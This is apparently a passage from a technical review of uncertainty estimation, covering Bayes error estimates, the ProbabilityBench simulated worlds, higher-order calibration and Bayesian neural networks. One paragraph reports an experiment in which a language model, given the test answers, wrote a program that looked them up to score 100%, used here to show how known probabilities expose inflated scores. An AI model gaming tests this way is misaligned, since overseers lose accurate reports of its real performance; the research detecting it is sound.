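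Repeated labels leave some noise. If 80% of all possible labellers would choose "cat", the share who choose it in a sample of 50 will typically be off by five or six percentage points. More votes would reduce this noise, but they would not fix a mismatch between the question the labellers answered and how the benchmark's own labels were produced.

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, ran into this mismatch when they used CIFAR-10H to estimate the Bayes error of CIFAR-10. A Vision Transformer, an image network, made fewer errors than the estimated minimum, which should be impossible. They first suspected that the network had overfitted to the test images, but its error stayed below the estimate on a new test set too. A better explanation is that the two sets of labels were made differently. The makers of CIFAR-10 found images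 by searching the internet for words such as "cat" and then shrank them, whereas the CIFAR-10H labellers saw only the shrunken versions and were less sure. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from the CIFAR-10H votes, its error matched or slightly exceeded the estimate.

Many outcomes also happen only once. A bank can ask 50 experts whether a firm will default in a given year, but their votes show how expert opinion is divided, and the bank still sees only one outcome for that firm in that year.

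### Estimating the Bayes error

When the class probabilities are known, Ishida and colleagues estimate the Bayes error by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each input and averaging the results. This requires neither a model nor the inputs themselves.

If researchers use vote shares in place of the true probabilities, their estimate of the Bayes error tends to be too low. Suppose people are evenly split on every image and researchers ask two people about each. Half the time the two agree, so the smaller vote share is 0, and half the time they disagree, so it is 0.5. The average is 0.25, but the Bayes error is 0.5. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that this bias shrinks quickly with more votes if most inputs are far from an even split. For CIFAR-10 divided into animals and vehicles,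 with about 50 votes per image, their upper bound on the bias is below 0.003, compared with 0.557 under the earlier bound.

Ushio and colleagues also consider probabilities that are distorted in some unknown way, such as a doctor's subjective confidence. Calibrating these probabilities against observed outcomes may not be enough to estimate the Bayes error correctly. Suppose two classes are equally common and perfectly separable, so the Bayes error is zero. Assigning every input a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 0.5. They prove that calibrating with isotonic regression recovers the Bayes error as the amount of data grows, provided the distorted probabilities rank the inputs in the same order as the true probabilities.

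Both papers estimate a Bayes error for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Ishida and colleagues converted reviewers' average scores into acceptance probabilities and got estimates between 6.8% and 9.6% for 2017 to 2023. Ushio and colleagues describe the Bayes error as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one. That description seems too strong to me, because the data contain scores and decisions but no independent record of which papers were good.

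Nobody can check a Bayes error estimate directly on real data. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (2021) points out that researchers had compared such estimators only on simple synthetic data. It instead adds known amounts of label noise to real data and checks whether the estimate rises as it should. If a two-class task has a Bayes error of 0.05, flipping a random 20% of the labels raises it to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23. The method also needs an upper limit on the original Bayes error, which it takes from the test error of the best models. Dai and colleagues object that this limit fails if those models have overfitted to the test set.

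### Exact probabilities in text memos

ProbabilityBench, which Dai and colleagues published in October 2026, consists of simulated worlds written as text. In the peer-review world, the question is whether a conference will accept a paper. In the credit-risk world, it is whether a company will default within a year. A third, covert transfer, is an AI-safety audit.

Each case begins with a set of factors drawn with known probabilities, and a fixed rule determines the outcome from those factors. A memo then gives only some of the factors, so different sets can produce the same memo. The exact probability of default is the total probability of the sets that fit the memo and lead to default, divided by the total probability of all the sets that fit the memo.

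One credit memo describes a healthcare company in a contracting economy, with strong cash flow, limited access to refinancing and a moderate debt burden. It omits the cash buffer and the loan principal due soon. Under the simulated world's rules, the visible facts add up to 3.5 units. The hidden buffer adds 1, 3 or 5 units, the hidden principal subtracts 1, 3 or 6, and the company defaults if the total is below zero. Only the smallest buffer combined with the largest principal brings the total below zero (3.5 + 1 − 6 = −1.5). The probability of that combination is 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.1125. The rules also include a random adjustment that never appears in a memo. It is usually zero but occasionally changes the outcome, and with it included, the exact probability of default is 0.123.

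Writing a case up as a memo could make this calculation wrong if the wording gave clues about hidden factors or made the visible ones unclear. Dai and colleagues prevent both by using fixed templates. Each visible value has its own phrase, which doesn't depend on any hidden factor, and a program can recover every visible value from the memo. The memo therefore carries exactly the same information as a table of the visible values. It also contains eight irrelevant details, such as the number of charts in a company's report, which the model has to learn to ignore.

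Each world has three settings. In the peer review world, the memos include all eight quality factors in the Low setting, leave out the paper's novelty in Medium, and leave out both its novelty and its technical validity in High. The Bayes error rises as the memos include less information.

| World | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 0.034 | 0.091 | 0.109 |
| Covert transfer | 0.019 | 0.074 | 0.145 |
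| Credit risk | 0.026 | 0.108 | 0.167 |

### How close the models came

Dai and colleagues tested 16 models at the Medium setting. Eight were generative language models, which write out a probability as text, and eight were decision models, which return one directly. Each model received 25 memos with their outcomes and then estimated probabilities for 300 new cases per world, in each of three runs with different random seeds.

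OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest mean KL divergence in peer review, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Both are generative models, but decision models were usually better value, producing ten of the 14 results that no other model beat on both price and accuracy. These comparisons use averages over the three seeds, and no statistical significance is claimed.

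The treatment of extreme answers also affects the ranking. KL divergence is infinite when a model gives zero probability to something that can happen, so Dai and colleagues limited stated probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999. This changed 1,149 answers, 731 of them from DeepSeek V4 Flash, so a different limit might well change that model's rank.

They then varied the number of labelled examples given to Jev (a decision model from TypeSafe AI) and GPT-5.6 Luna (a cheaper model related to Terra), using 500 cases per world and seed. In peer review, going from no examples to 50 lowered Jev's mean KL divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 but raised Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. Both models improved with examples in credit risk. In covert transfer, Jev barely changed and Luna did best with no examples. Luna's results varied a good deal between seeds.

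The simulated conference accepts 24.1% of papers, so a model that gives every paper a 0.241 chance of acceptance is perfectly calibrated but uninformative, like the earlier Model A. Its KL divergence equals the information the memos carry about the outcome. At Medium, the entropy of the outcome is 0.797 bits before reading a memo and 0.280 bits on average afterwards, a difference of 0.517 bits, or about 0.36 nats. With 50 examples, Luna did worse on average than a model that only repeats the base rate. Luna could have roughly estimated that rate by counting the acceptances in its examples. Jev did better than the base rate but missed more than half of the available information.

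These results don't show that the models are equally poor at judging real papers. The exact probability is the right answer for someone who knows the simulated conference's rules, and a few dozen examples reveal little about those rules. At the High setting, the combinations of factors covered by 50 examples account for only about 3.8% of cases in peer review and 1.0% in credit risk. Part of the KL divergence therefore reflects how well a model guesses invented rules from a small sample. Knowledge of real conferences could help or mislead the model, depending on how closely the invented rules resemble real ones.

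The templates also remove much of what makes natural text difficult. Real reviews are vague, contradict one another and omit things for reasons that may be related to the outcome. Dai and colleagues suggest freer prose as a next step, but the probabilities would still be exact only if the prose kept all the visible information and revealed none of the hidden information. The best model already differed between these three worlds, so there is little reason to expect the ranking to hold on a natural task.

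Known probabilities also help detect inflated test scores. In another experiment, Luna wrote prediction programs, and in some trials it had access to the test answers and instructions to maximize accuracy on them. One program for credit risk at Low looked up the answers and got 100% right, although the best achievable accuracy from the memos was 97.5%. Scored against the true probabilities, the same predictions had an expected accuracy of 96.1%. Without the answer file, the program got 83.8% of the test cases right.

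### Testing the measuring tools

The simulated worlds also let Dai and colleagues check estimates of calibration and Bayes error against the correct values. Even the true probabilities had a positive estimated multicalibration error at every sample size, because the measure takes the largest of several hundred noisy gaps (about 50 groups with ten confidence bins each). The estimates approached the correct values as the samples grew, and the base rate scored much worse than a logistic regression. It makes sense to compare such a score with what a perfect forecaster would get from the same number of cases.

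Their test of nearest-neighbour estimators of the Bayes error was more discouraging. The simplest of these predicts that each case will have the same outcome as the most similar case in the other half of the sample. With unlimited data, the Bayes error lies between (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2 and r, where r is the rule's error rate. If r is 0.18, for example, the Bayes error should lie between 0.10 and 0.18.

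In peer review and credit risk, the whole estimated range often lay above the true Bayes error even with 4,000 cases, especially at Low. The most similar case in a sample of that size may not be similar enough, which raises r and both ends of the range. Removing the irrelevant details helped but did not solve the problem at Low. Such overestimates are risky because they make a model's avoidable mistakes look unavoidable.

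### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, imagine a model that gives each X-ray in a group a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan might be ambiguous, with a true probability of 0.5, in which case the uncertainty is aleatoric. Or half the scans might clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half that it isn't, but the model can't tell them apart, in which case the uncertainty is epistemic. The model is calibrated in the ordinary sense in both cases, and one label per scan isn't enough to distinguish them.

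With two independent labels per scan, we can tell these cases apart, because the labels disagree half the time if every scan is ambiguous and never if every scan is clear. We can also calculate how much the true probability p of a positive label varies across scans. A scan gets two positive labels with probability p², so the variance of p is the share of scans with two positive labels minus the square of the overall positive share. This is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the ambiguous scans and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the clear ones.

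The same calculation would give the grouping loss, for which Perez-Lebel and colleagues could only give a lower bound. For the sharp and blurred scans, with error probabilities of 5% and 35%, both labels would contradict the model on 6.25% of scans. Subtracting the square of the average error rate gives a variance of 0.0625 − 0.2² = 0.0225, or a standard deviation of 0.15. The calculation would not identify which scans were blurred.

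A higher-order predictor outputs a distribution of probabilities, for example that the probability is 0 for half of a group of scans and 1 for the other half. It is higher-order calibrated if the true probabilities of the inputs that receive each forecast have the distribution it gives. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the predictor's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the true average aleatoric uncertainty for those inputs, and that the remaining uncertainty comes from grouping inputs with different probabilities.

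They tested the idea on CIFAR-10H, using half the images to adjust an ordinary image network and half to evaluate it. Using more labels per image made the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty more accurate, and using more than two clearly helped. Images with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects that were closely cropped or seen from unusual angles, but that people recognized easily. Images with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were often of poor quality, and people disagreed about what they showed.

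A few labels per input can't recover the full distribution of true probabilities, though. If every input has a probability of 0.5, the share of positive labels among two can still be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the inputs seem to have different probabilities. Dai and colleagues measured this effect in credit risk by fitting the distribution of these shares. With two labels per input, the fitted distribution was on average 0.017 from the correct distribution of shares but 0.144 from the distribution of true probabilities. The gap narrowed with more labels, up to the 50 per input that they tried. However, the number of examples that the method of Ahdritz and colleagues needs also grows quickly, with the number of classes raised to the power of the number of labels per input. Extra labels can't be collected for outcomes that occur only once, such as a patient's recovery.

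## Bayesian neural networks as a source of explicit uncertainty

An ordinary neural network has one fixed set of weights. Many other sets would have fitted the training data about as well, and they may give different predictions for a new input. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, so it averages over the predictions of these alternatives. How much those predictions differ is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

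### From prior to prediction

Researchers first choose a prior, p(θ), which assigns a probability to each setting θ of the weights before training. A common choice is an independent normal distribution centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the labels in the training data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

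p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

The prediction for a new input x averages the class probabilities over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = sum over all θ of p(y | x, θ) × p(θ | D)

Suppose only two settings of the weights are possible, A and B, and the prior gives each a probability of 0.5. The training data are three labelled photographs. A gives the three labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, so its likelihood is 0.648. B gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, so its likelihood is 0.18. The posterior is therefore 0.78 for A and 0.22 for B. If A gives a new photograph a 0.95 probability of showing a fox and B gives it 0.30, the BNN's probability is 0.78 × 0.95 + 0.22 × 0.30 = 0.81. Ordinary training would have picked A, which fits the data better, and the trained network's probability would have been 0.95.

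With millions of weights, the sum becomes an integral that nobody can calculate. Researchers instead sample several sets of weights from an approximate posterior, run the network once with each set, and average the outputs.

### Approximating the posterior

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to be as close to the posterior as possible. Dayton, Schizas and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets*, give the quantity to minimize:

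KL(q, prior) − average over q of log p(D | θ)

The first term keeps q close to the prior, and the second rewards fitting the training labels. In the usual mean-field version, q gives each weight an independent normal distribution, so training learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single value. This form of the KL divergence heavily penalizes a q that covers weights that are very unlikely under the posterior, but only lightly penalizes one that misses weights that are plausible under it, so q is often too narrow.

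The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and measures how sharply the log posterior falls as the weights move away from their trained values. It then fits a normal distribution with the same curvature. If the log posterior falls by 2d² when a weight moves a distance d, the standard deviation for that weight is 0.5. The curvature matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries, so researchers usually keep only its diagonal, the part for the last layer, or some other compressed form.

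Samples from this normal distribution can fit the training data badly, because the region of good weights is often curved. One remedy is to let the weights vary only in directions that leave the outputs on the training data (almost) unchanged. For example, a model might have output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and be trained only on examples where x₂ was zero. Changing w₂ does not affect the training outputs, so samples that differ only in w₂ agree on the training data. They disagree when x₂ is not zero, and the model should be uncertain there because it saw no such inputs in training.

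Monte Carlo dropout uses dropout, a common training technique that sets a random selection of a network's units to zero on each training pass. Dropout normally stops after training. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that leaving it on and averaging many passes can approximate Bayesian inference. The method requires only one trained network, but the spread of its outputs depends on the dropout rate. If a unit contributes 1 to the output and dropout removes it 10% of the time, the unit adds a variance of 0.09 regardless of how much training data there is.

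Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples a network's weights by treating the negative log posterior as a landscape, where lower points are weights with higher posterior density. It simulates how a ball would roll from the current weights after a random push, then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the samples follow the true posterior in the long run. It assumes nothing about the posterior's shape, but each step of the simulation requires a gradient over the whole training set.

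A deep ensemble is a set of ordinary networks, often five, trained from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of their outputs.

| Method | Cost of training | Cost of a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | One network with twice the parameters | One pass per sample |
| Laplace approximation | One network plus a curvature calculation | One pass per sample, or a linear approximation |
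| Monte Carlo dropout | One network | One pass per sample |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Up to thousands of full-data gradients per sample | One pass per stored sample |
| Deep ensemble | Several networks | One pass per network |

### Whether deep ensembles are Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017 as an alternative to BNNs. The procedure does not weight the networks by their posterior probability. In the fox example, if half of all training runs ended at A and half at B, a large ensemble would give a probability of 0.625, although the posterior gives 0.81. Adding more networks would not help, because the average depends on how often training ends at A and at B.

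Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that ensembles approximate the Bayesian average well. The posterior of a neural network has many separate regions of good weights. Mean-field variational inference and the Laplace approximation usually describe one region in detail, whereas the networks in an ensemble tend to end up in different regions. If the regions make different predictions, five networks from five regions may approximate the average better than a hundred samples from one.

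*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence for this view. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on image and text networks, using 512 of Google's specialized chips, and took the results as a reference for the true posterior. Deep ensembles gave predictions closer to this reference than mean-field variational inference did. So an ensemble can be the better approximation in practice, though it is not guaranteed to approach the posterior as more networks are added.

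### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

With several samples of the weights, we can split the entropy of a prediction into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The total entropy is the entropy of the averaged class probabilities. The aleatoric part is the entropy of each sample's prediction, averaged over the samples. The epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part, which equals the mutual information between the label and the weights.

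Here are two cases with two classes and two samples each, in nats.

| Probability of the first class | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

In the first case, each sample spreads its probability across different answers because the input doesn't settle which is right. In the second, each sample puts nearly all its probability on one answer, but that answer differs between samples. More training data might resolve the second case by ruling out one of the samples, but it wouldn't help with the first.

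In both cases the averaged probability is 0.5, so a calibrated model would be wrong half the time. Knowing how much of the uncertainty is epistemic and how much is aleatoric doesn't change that. It may help someone decide whether to collect more data, but the epistemic part is a poor substitute for an error probability. The first case has no epistemic uncertainty, so anyone who ranked predictions by it would treat that case as perfectly safe.

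For predictions of a quantity, researchers usually split the variance instead. Suppose two dropout passes predict 480 and 520 kelvin, each with a noise standard deviation of 60. The aleatoric variance is 60² = 3,600, the epistemic variance is 20² = 400, and the total standard deviation is √4,000, or about 63. The network learns the noise level from a loss that divides each squared error by the predicted variance and adds the logarithm of that variance, so overestimating the noise also increases the loss.

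Wager, Moustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks*, tested aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. They trained a Monte Carlo dropout network to predict the Curie temperature, above which a material loses its permanent magnetism, and repeated the test on ten random splits of the data. They measured calibration by comparing the share of true values that should fall inside prediction intervals with the share that did. The average gap was 0.039 for total uncertainty, 0.055 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.256 for epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic estimates were badly overconfident, with an average standard deviation of 36 kelvin when the average absolute error was 96 kelvin.

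The epistemic estimate may still have been correct. Epistemic uncertainty excludes measurement noise, so even a perfect estimate of it would produce intervals too narrow for measured values. But the result shows that the epistemic part alone is inadequate as an error bar. It was also the least useful of the network's three signals for ranking predictions, since the average error fell most slowly when Wager and colleagues used it to discard the most uncertain ones.

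A bagged random forest, which averages many decision trees, served as a comparison. Its uncertainty came from disagreement among the trees, and its calibration gap was 0.254, about as bad as that of the network's epistemic uncertainty. The forest's uncertainty estimates were far too small, but they ranked its predictions usefully, and discarding the most uncertain ones reduced the error faster than for any other model.

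It is harder to check whether the two parts measure what their names suggest. Dayton and colleagues blended pairs of handwritten digits, such as a 0 and a 3, and found that epistemic uncertainty was highest near the middle of the blend. They take this as a sign that their BNNs detect unfamiliar images. But an even blend of a 0 and a 3 is ambiguous as well as unfamiliar, and total uncertainty peaked in the same place. A better test would include unfamiliar images that people can recognize easily, like the closely cropped objects that Ahdritz and colleagues identified with repeated labels.

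The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what the model allows to vary. In *Beyond Car Sharing*, Lobato, Achir and Viana (2026) used BNNs to forecast how much computing capacity the cars near a mobile base station could lend to other users, estimating this capacity from the recorded movements of Beijing taxis. When they forecast with one kind of uncertainty at a time, aleatoric uncertainty mostly determined the low end of the forecast at the steadier stations, and epistemic uncertainty mattered more at the volatile ones. However, each station's model had a single noise level for all times of day. If traffic was noisier at rush hour, the model could only represent the extra noise as epistemic uncertainty, even though more data would not remove it.

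*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared many methods on image classification and found none that properly separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The two scores tended to rank images in much the same order. The mathematical split is exact for any given set of samples, but its parts can still be inaccurate. For example, if all the samples assign the same wrong probabilities, the epistemic part is zero.

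### When Bayesian probabilities are calibrated

A BNN is certain to be calibrated when the weights that generate the labels really are drawn at random from the prior and the labels then follow the likelihood. In that case, the averaged probability is the correct probability given the input and the training data. If we repeated the fox example many times, choosing A or B by a fair coin toss each time, 81% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.81 would be right.

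The guarantee is an average over draws from the prior. In any one repetition, the chance of a fox is 0.95 if A is true and 0.30 if B is true. The guarantee also requires the prior, the likelihood and the calculation to be correct, and the fox example shows how much each can matter.

| What goes wrong | Stated probability | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| B is true nine times in ten, but the prior gives it 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
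| The likelihood counts each photograph twice | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| The approximation keeps only A | 0.95 | 0.81 |

#### The likelihood

The best-known evidence of a problem in real networks is the cold posterior effect, which Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) described in *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and sampled from the result. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a lower T concentrates probability on the weights that fit best. In the fox example, T = 0.5 has the same effect as counting each photograph twice.

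If the prior and likelihood were right, no posterior temperature should do better on average than T = 1. Wenzel and colleagues tested this with an image network on CIFAR-10 and a text network on film reviews. At T = 1, the Bayesian average predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network, but at temperatures well below 1 it predicted better.

One explanation for the cold posterior effect is that the usual likelihood gives the labels too little weight. Aitchison argued in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that benchmark makers tend to keep images with clear labels. A label that three people would independently agree on is stronger evidence than one person's opinion, and a sharper likelihood would reflect this. Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies such as mirrored photographs, raises a similar problem because there is no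 obvious way to count the copies. Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo without augmentation, found little sign of the effect, and concluded that augmentation was largely responsible for it.

This helps explain the effect, but most image classifiers do use augmentation. Practitioners also adjust the balance between prior and data by hand. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, multiply the KL term of variational inference by a factor β and recommend tuning it on validation data. They note that a higher β may improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs but worsen predictions on familiar ones. This tuning is reasonable, but any resulting calibration comes as much from the validation data as from Bayes' rule.

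#### The prior

Nobody has beliefs about the values of individual weights in a network, so researchers choose priors mostly for convenience, which can have odd consequences. Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for their image network from a standard normal prior and found that each resulting network tended to assign almost every image to the same class.

With enough data, the prior's influence would fade in a small model. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) examined whether this also happens when the network grows with the data. To calculate the posterior exactly, they simplified the problem by allowing the inner layers only a finite number of settings. Each setting leaves an ordinary Bayesian linear regression for the last layer, so the predictive distribution is a weighted sum of normal distributions, one per setting, with weights that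 depend on how well the setting explains the training data.

In one experiment, Fisher and Marzouk constructed 1,000 settings of a two-layer network to fit the training data equally well. Many of these settings made different predictions for the same new input. When the number of training examples, the number of inputs and the width of the network grew in proportion, the variance of the prediction did not shrink, and it increased in their summary of selected network sizes. Because the settings fit the data equally well, how much each one counted depended on the prior. They conclude that the full Bayesian prediction may be poorly calibrated. However, they did not measure calibration on real tasks, and a prior that puts all its weight on equally good settings is a deliberately difficult case.

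The results of Izmailov and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since they changed little between several types of prior. But all of those priors were simple distributions over individual weights, so the comparison is weak evidence about priors that encode knowledge of the task.

#### The approximation

Fisher and Marzouk also calculated how much an approximation can miss. They drew 200,000 settings of the inner layer from a normal distribution and counted how many contributed noticeably to the prediction. With ten inputs, up to 98% of the settings did, depending on the width of the network and the amount of data. With more inputs, and about as many training examples as units in the last layer, often only one did. An approximation built around one good setting would be far too confident in the first case but adequate in the second.

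However, a more accurate approximation of the posterior does not necessarily give better calibrated predictions. An approximation that is too narrow resembles a cold posterior, and cold posteriors sometimes predict better. If the prior or likelihood makes the true posterior too wide, a narrow approximation can partly cancel the error. Good calibration on a test set is therefore not evidence that a method approximates the posterior accurately.

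### Tests under distribution shift

A BNN ought to be particularly useful when inputs differ from the training data, because sets of weights that give similar predictions on familiar inputs can give different predictions on unfamiliar ones. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by comparing ordinary networks, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles on images, text and advertising clicks. For the images, they measured accuracy and calibration under increasingly severe corruptions such as blur and noise.

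Ovadia and colleagues found that every method got worse as the shift increased. Temperature scaling worked well on unchanged images but fell behind other methods on corrupted ones, since a temperature that suits familiar images may not suit corrupted ones. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and about five networks gave much of the benefit. Variational inference was promising on small image datasets but hard to get working on larger ones. The results thus show a clear advantage for averaging over several networks, but much less support for the standard Bayesian approximations.

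It was still possible that those approximations were too crude. Izmailov and colleagues could test this because they had samples from something close to the true posterior. On unchanged test data, these samples predicted better than deep ensembles. On corrupted images they did surprisingly badly, and often worse than ordinarily trained networks.

A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), by Izmailov and others, explains why. The corner pixels in images of handwritten digits are always black, with a value of zero, so the training data don't constrain the weights attached to them. These weights are therefore as random under the posterior as under the prior, whereas ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks them towards zero. Noise in the corners then barely affects the ordinary network, but it changes the output of each network sampled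 from the posterior by a different random amount.

As in the earlier example of w₂ and x₂, the freedom that makes the samples disagree on unfamiliar inputs also makes their average less accurate. The disagreement is useful if someone will set the uncertain cases aside, but harmful if the system has to answer every case.

### Recent comparisons with ensembles

Lobato and colleagues compared the BNN with an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout on forecasting capacity one second ahead at 45 base stations. They trained on four days, calibrated on a fifth day and tested on a sixth. They measured the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of prediction intervals at four levels from 50% to 95%. They call this measure ECE, although it applies to intervals rather than a classifier's confidence.

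| | BNN | Ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage gap, percentage points | 13.2 | 18.0 | 19.8 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 95.7% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Median width of 95% intervals | 287 | 313 | 1,006 |
| Median absolute error of the forecast | 36 | 20 | 35 |

The BNN had the best calibration and the narrowest intervals, and the calibration difference was statistically significant across the stations. But the ensemble's forecasts were considerably more accurate. Lobato and colleagues also adjusted the temperature of the BNN's uncertainty for the 95% level and did not report whether they did the same for the other models, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the Bayesian method. A gap of 13.2 points is also large in itself. The forecasts were overconfident at the steadiest stations and underconfident at the volatile ones, which a single temperature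 cannot fix.

Toure and Stephens tried to reduce the number of parameters in BNNs. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. They write W as the product of A and the transpose of B, where A and B have only r columns each, and put independent normal distributions on the entries of A and B. For a 256 by 256 layer with r = 16, this reduces the number of means and standard deviations from 131,072 to 16,384. Entries in the same row of W share entries of A, so their uncertainties are generally correlated, whereas mean-field inference on W makes them independent. The posterior is "singular" because all its probability lies on matrices of rank r or less, which take up zero volume in the space of all matrices.

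They compared this low-rank BNN with four or five training runs of each competing model on three tasks: predicting deaths in intensive care from 44 measurements, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and forecasting air pollution in Beijing. They also tested whether each model's uncertainty could be used to distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, namely records of newborns, news articles and data from Guangzhou.

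| Task and measure | Single network | Ensemble of five | Mean-field BNN | Low-rank BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, log loss | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.401 | 0.433 |
| Intensive care, AUROC for newborns | 0.500 | 0.738 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| Film reviews, log loss | 0.490 | 0.434 | 0.552 | 0.527 |
| Film reviews, AUROC for news articles | 0.500 | 0.657 | 0.622 | 0.640 |
| Air pollution, values inside the interval | – | 31% | 79% | 79% |
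| Air pollution, AUROC for Guangzhou | 0.500 | 0.730 | 0.492 | 0.710 |

On both classification tasks, the single ordinary network had a lower log loss than either BNN. The intensive care results were especially poor. About 8.4% of the patients died, so a model that gave every patient an 8.4% risk would have a log loss of about 0.288 (if the test set had the same death rate). The low-rank BNN's log loss was much higher, so its probabilities were not informative, even though it ranked patients by their risk of death quite well (AUROC 0.895).

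The low-rank BNN was better than the ensemble at identifying newborns, but a model can still make correct predictions for unfamiliar inputs. Only 1.1% of the newborns died, so a model that predicted survival for all of them would be right 98.9% of the time. The single network scored 0.500 on the classification tasks because uncertainty was measured by mutual information, which is always zero for a network with only one set of weights. The comparison therefore does not show whether the network's ordinary softmax confidence would have done as well.

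The ensemble's coverage on air pollution may have been only 31% because its intervals left out the noise in the measurements. The single network gave no interval, so the ensemble's intervals presumably came only from disagreement among its members. This would be the same mistake as using the epistemic part as an error bar. Ensembles whose members also predict a noise level, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed for such tasks, should do better. Toure and Stephens also tried SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights a network passes through late in training. Its intervals contained 97% of the values but were very wide.

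The low-rank BNN saved training time, but less than its number of parameters suggests. On the film reviews, it had 1.5 million parameters, against 19.8 million for the mean-field BNN and 49.6 million for the ensemble. In a controlled test, one pass through the training data took 5.9 seconds for the low-rank BNN, 6.5 for the mean-field BNN and 19.0 for the ensemble. Toure and Stephens found that an ensemble of five low-rank BNNs was better calibrated than one, which suggests that a single low-rank posterior had missed some useful variety.

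BNNs may have a clearer advantage when training data are scarce. Dayton and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits from scanned mail, using between 25% and 100% of the training images, and averaged ten runs of each. The Bayesian networks had a lower calibration error than the ordinary ones, noticeably so when there were few training images. On blurred digits they were also better calibrated for the first 20 passes through the data, but the ordinary networks eventually caught up. In the Bayesian networks, only the last layers were Bayesian. Some networks also had special convolutional layers, and making those Bayesian too had worsened performance.

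### The case for Bayesian methods in large models

The most prominent recent defence of the field is *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024). It argues that research has focused too much on accuracy for large image and language datasets, and has neglected uncertainty, scientific data, and systems that choose what to learn next or keep learning over time. It argues that Bayesian methods could help with all of these. The paper acknowledges that these methods require a lot of computation and that priors are difficult to choose, and proposes combining the methods with large pretrained models.

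Gelada and Buckman made the main objection in a 2020 essay, *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks*. A large network can fit its training labels with weights that generalize well, but also with weights that give nonsense on every new input. Both sets of weights fit the data perfectly, so they have the same likelihood. Unless the prior strongly favours the good weights, the posterior will include the bad ones, and its uncertainty estimates will mean little. They doubted that anyone had shown that the usual priors favour the good weights strongly enough.

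The results of Izmailov and colleagues count against the strongest version of this objection, because their Bayesian networks predicted better than deep ensembles on familiar images, which an average over bad weights could not have done. Their results on corrupted images support a weaker version, in which the prior matters wherever the training data provide no information, which is also where people would most like to rely on the uncertainty. The position paper's case seems strongest for small datasets and for deciding what data to collect, where a rough estimate of epistemic uncertainty can be useful without being calibrated. The Bayesian derivation adds little reason to trust a stated probability unless somebody has also checked such probabilities against outcomes.

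For language models, the usual compromise is to apply Bayesian methods to only a small part of the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a language model by freezing its original weights and adding the product of two thin matrices to some of them. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2024) applied the Laplace approximation to these added matrices in LLaMA 2, a model with 7 billion weights. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, ordinary fine-tuning on small datasets made the model very overconfident. The Bayesian version was much better calibrated and about as accurate.

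This result is useful for fine-tuning, where data are often scarce and a few million added weights can easily overfit. But every sample shares the same billions of frozen weights. If the model learned something false in its original training and the fine-tuning data don't contradict it, all the samples will tend to repeat the error with similar confidence, so the epistemic part of the uncertainty will be close to zero.

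## Benchmarks of confidence scores as failure detectors
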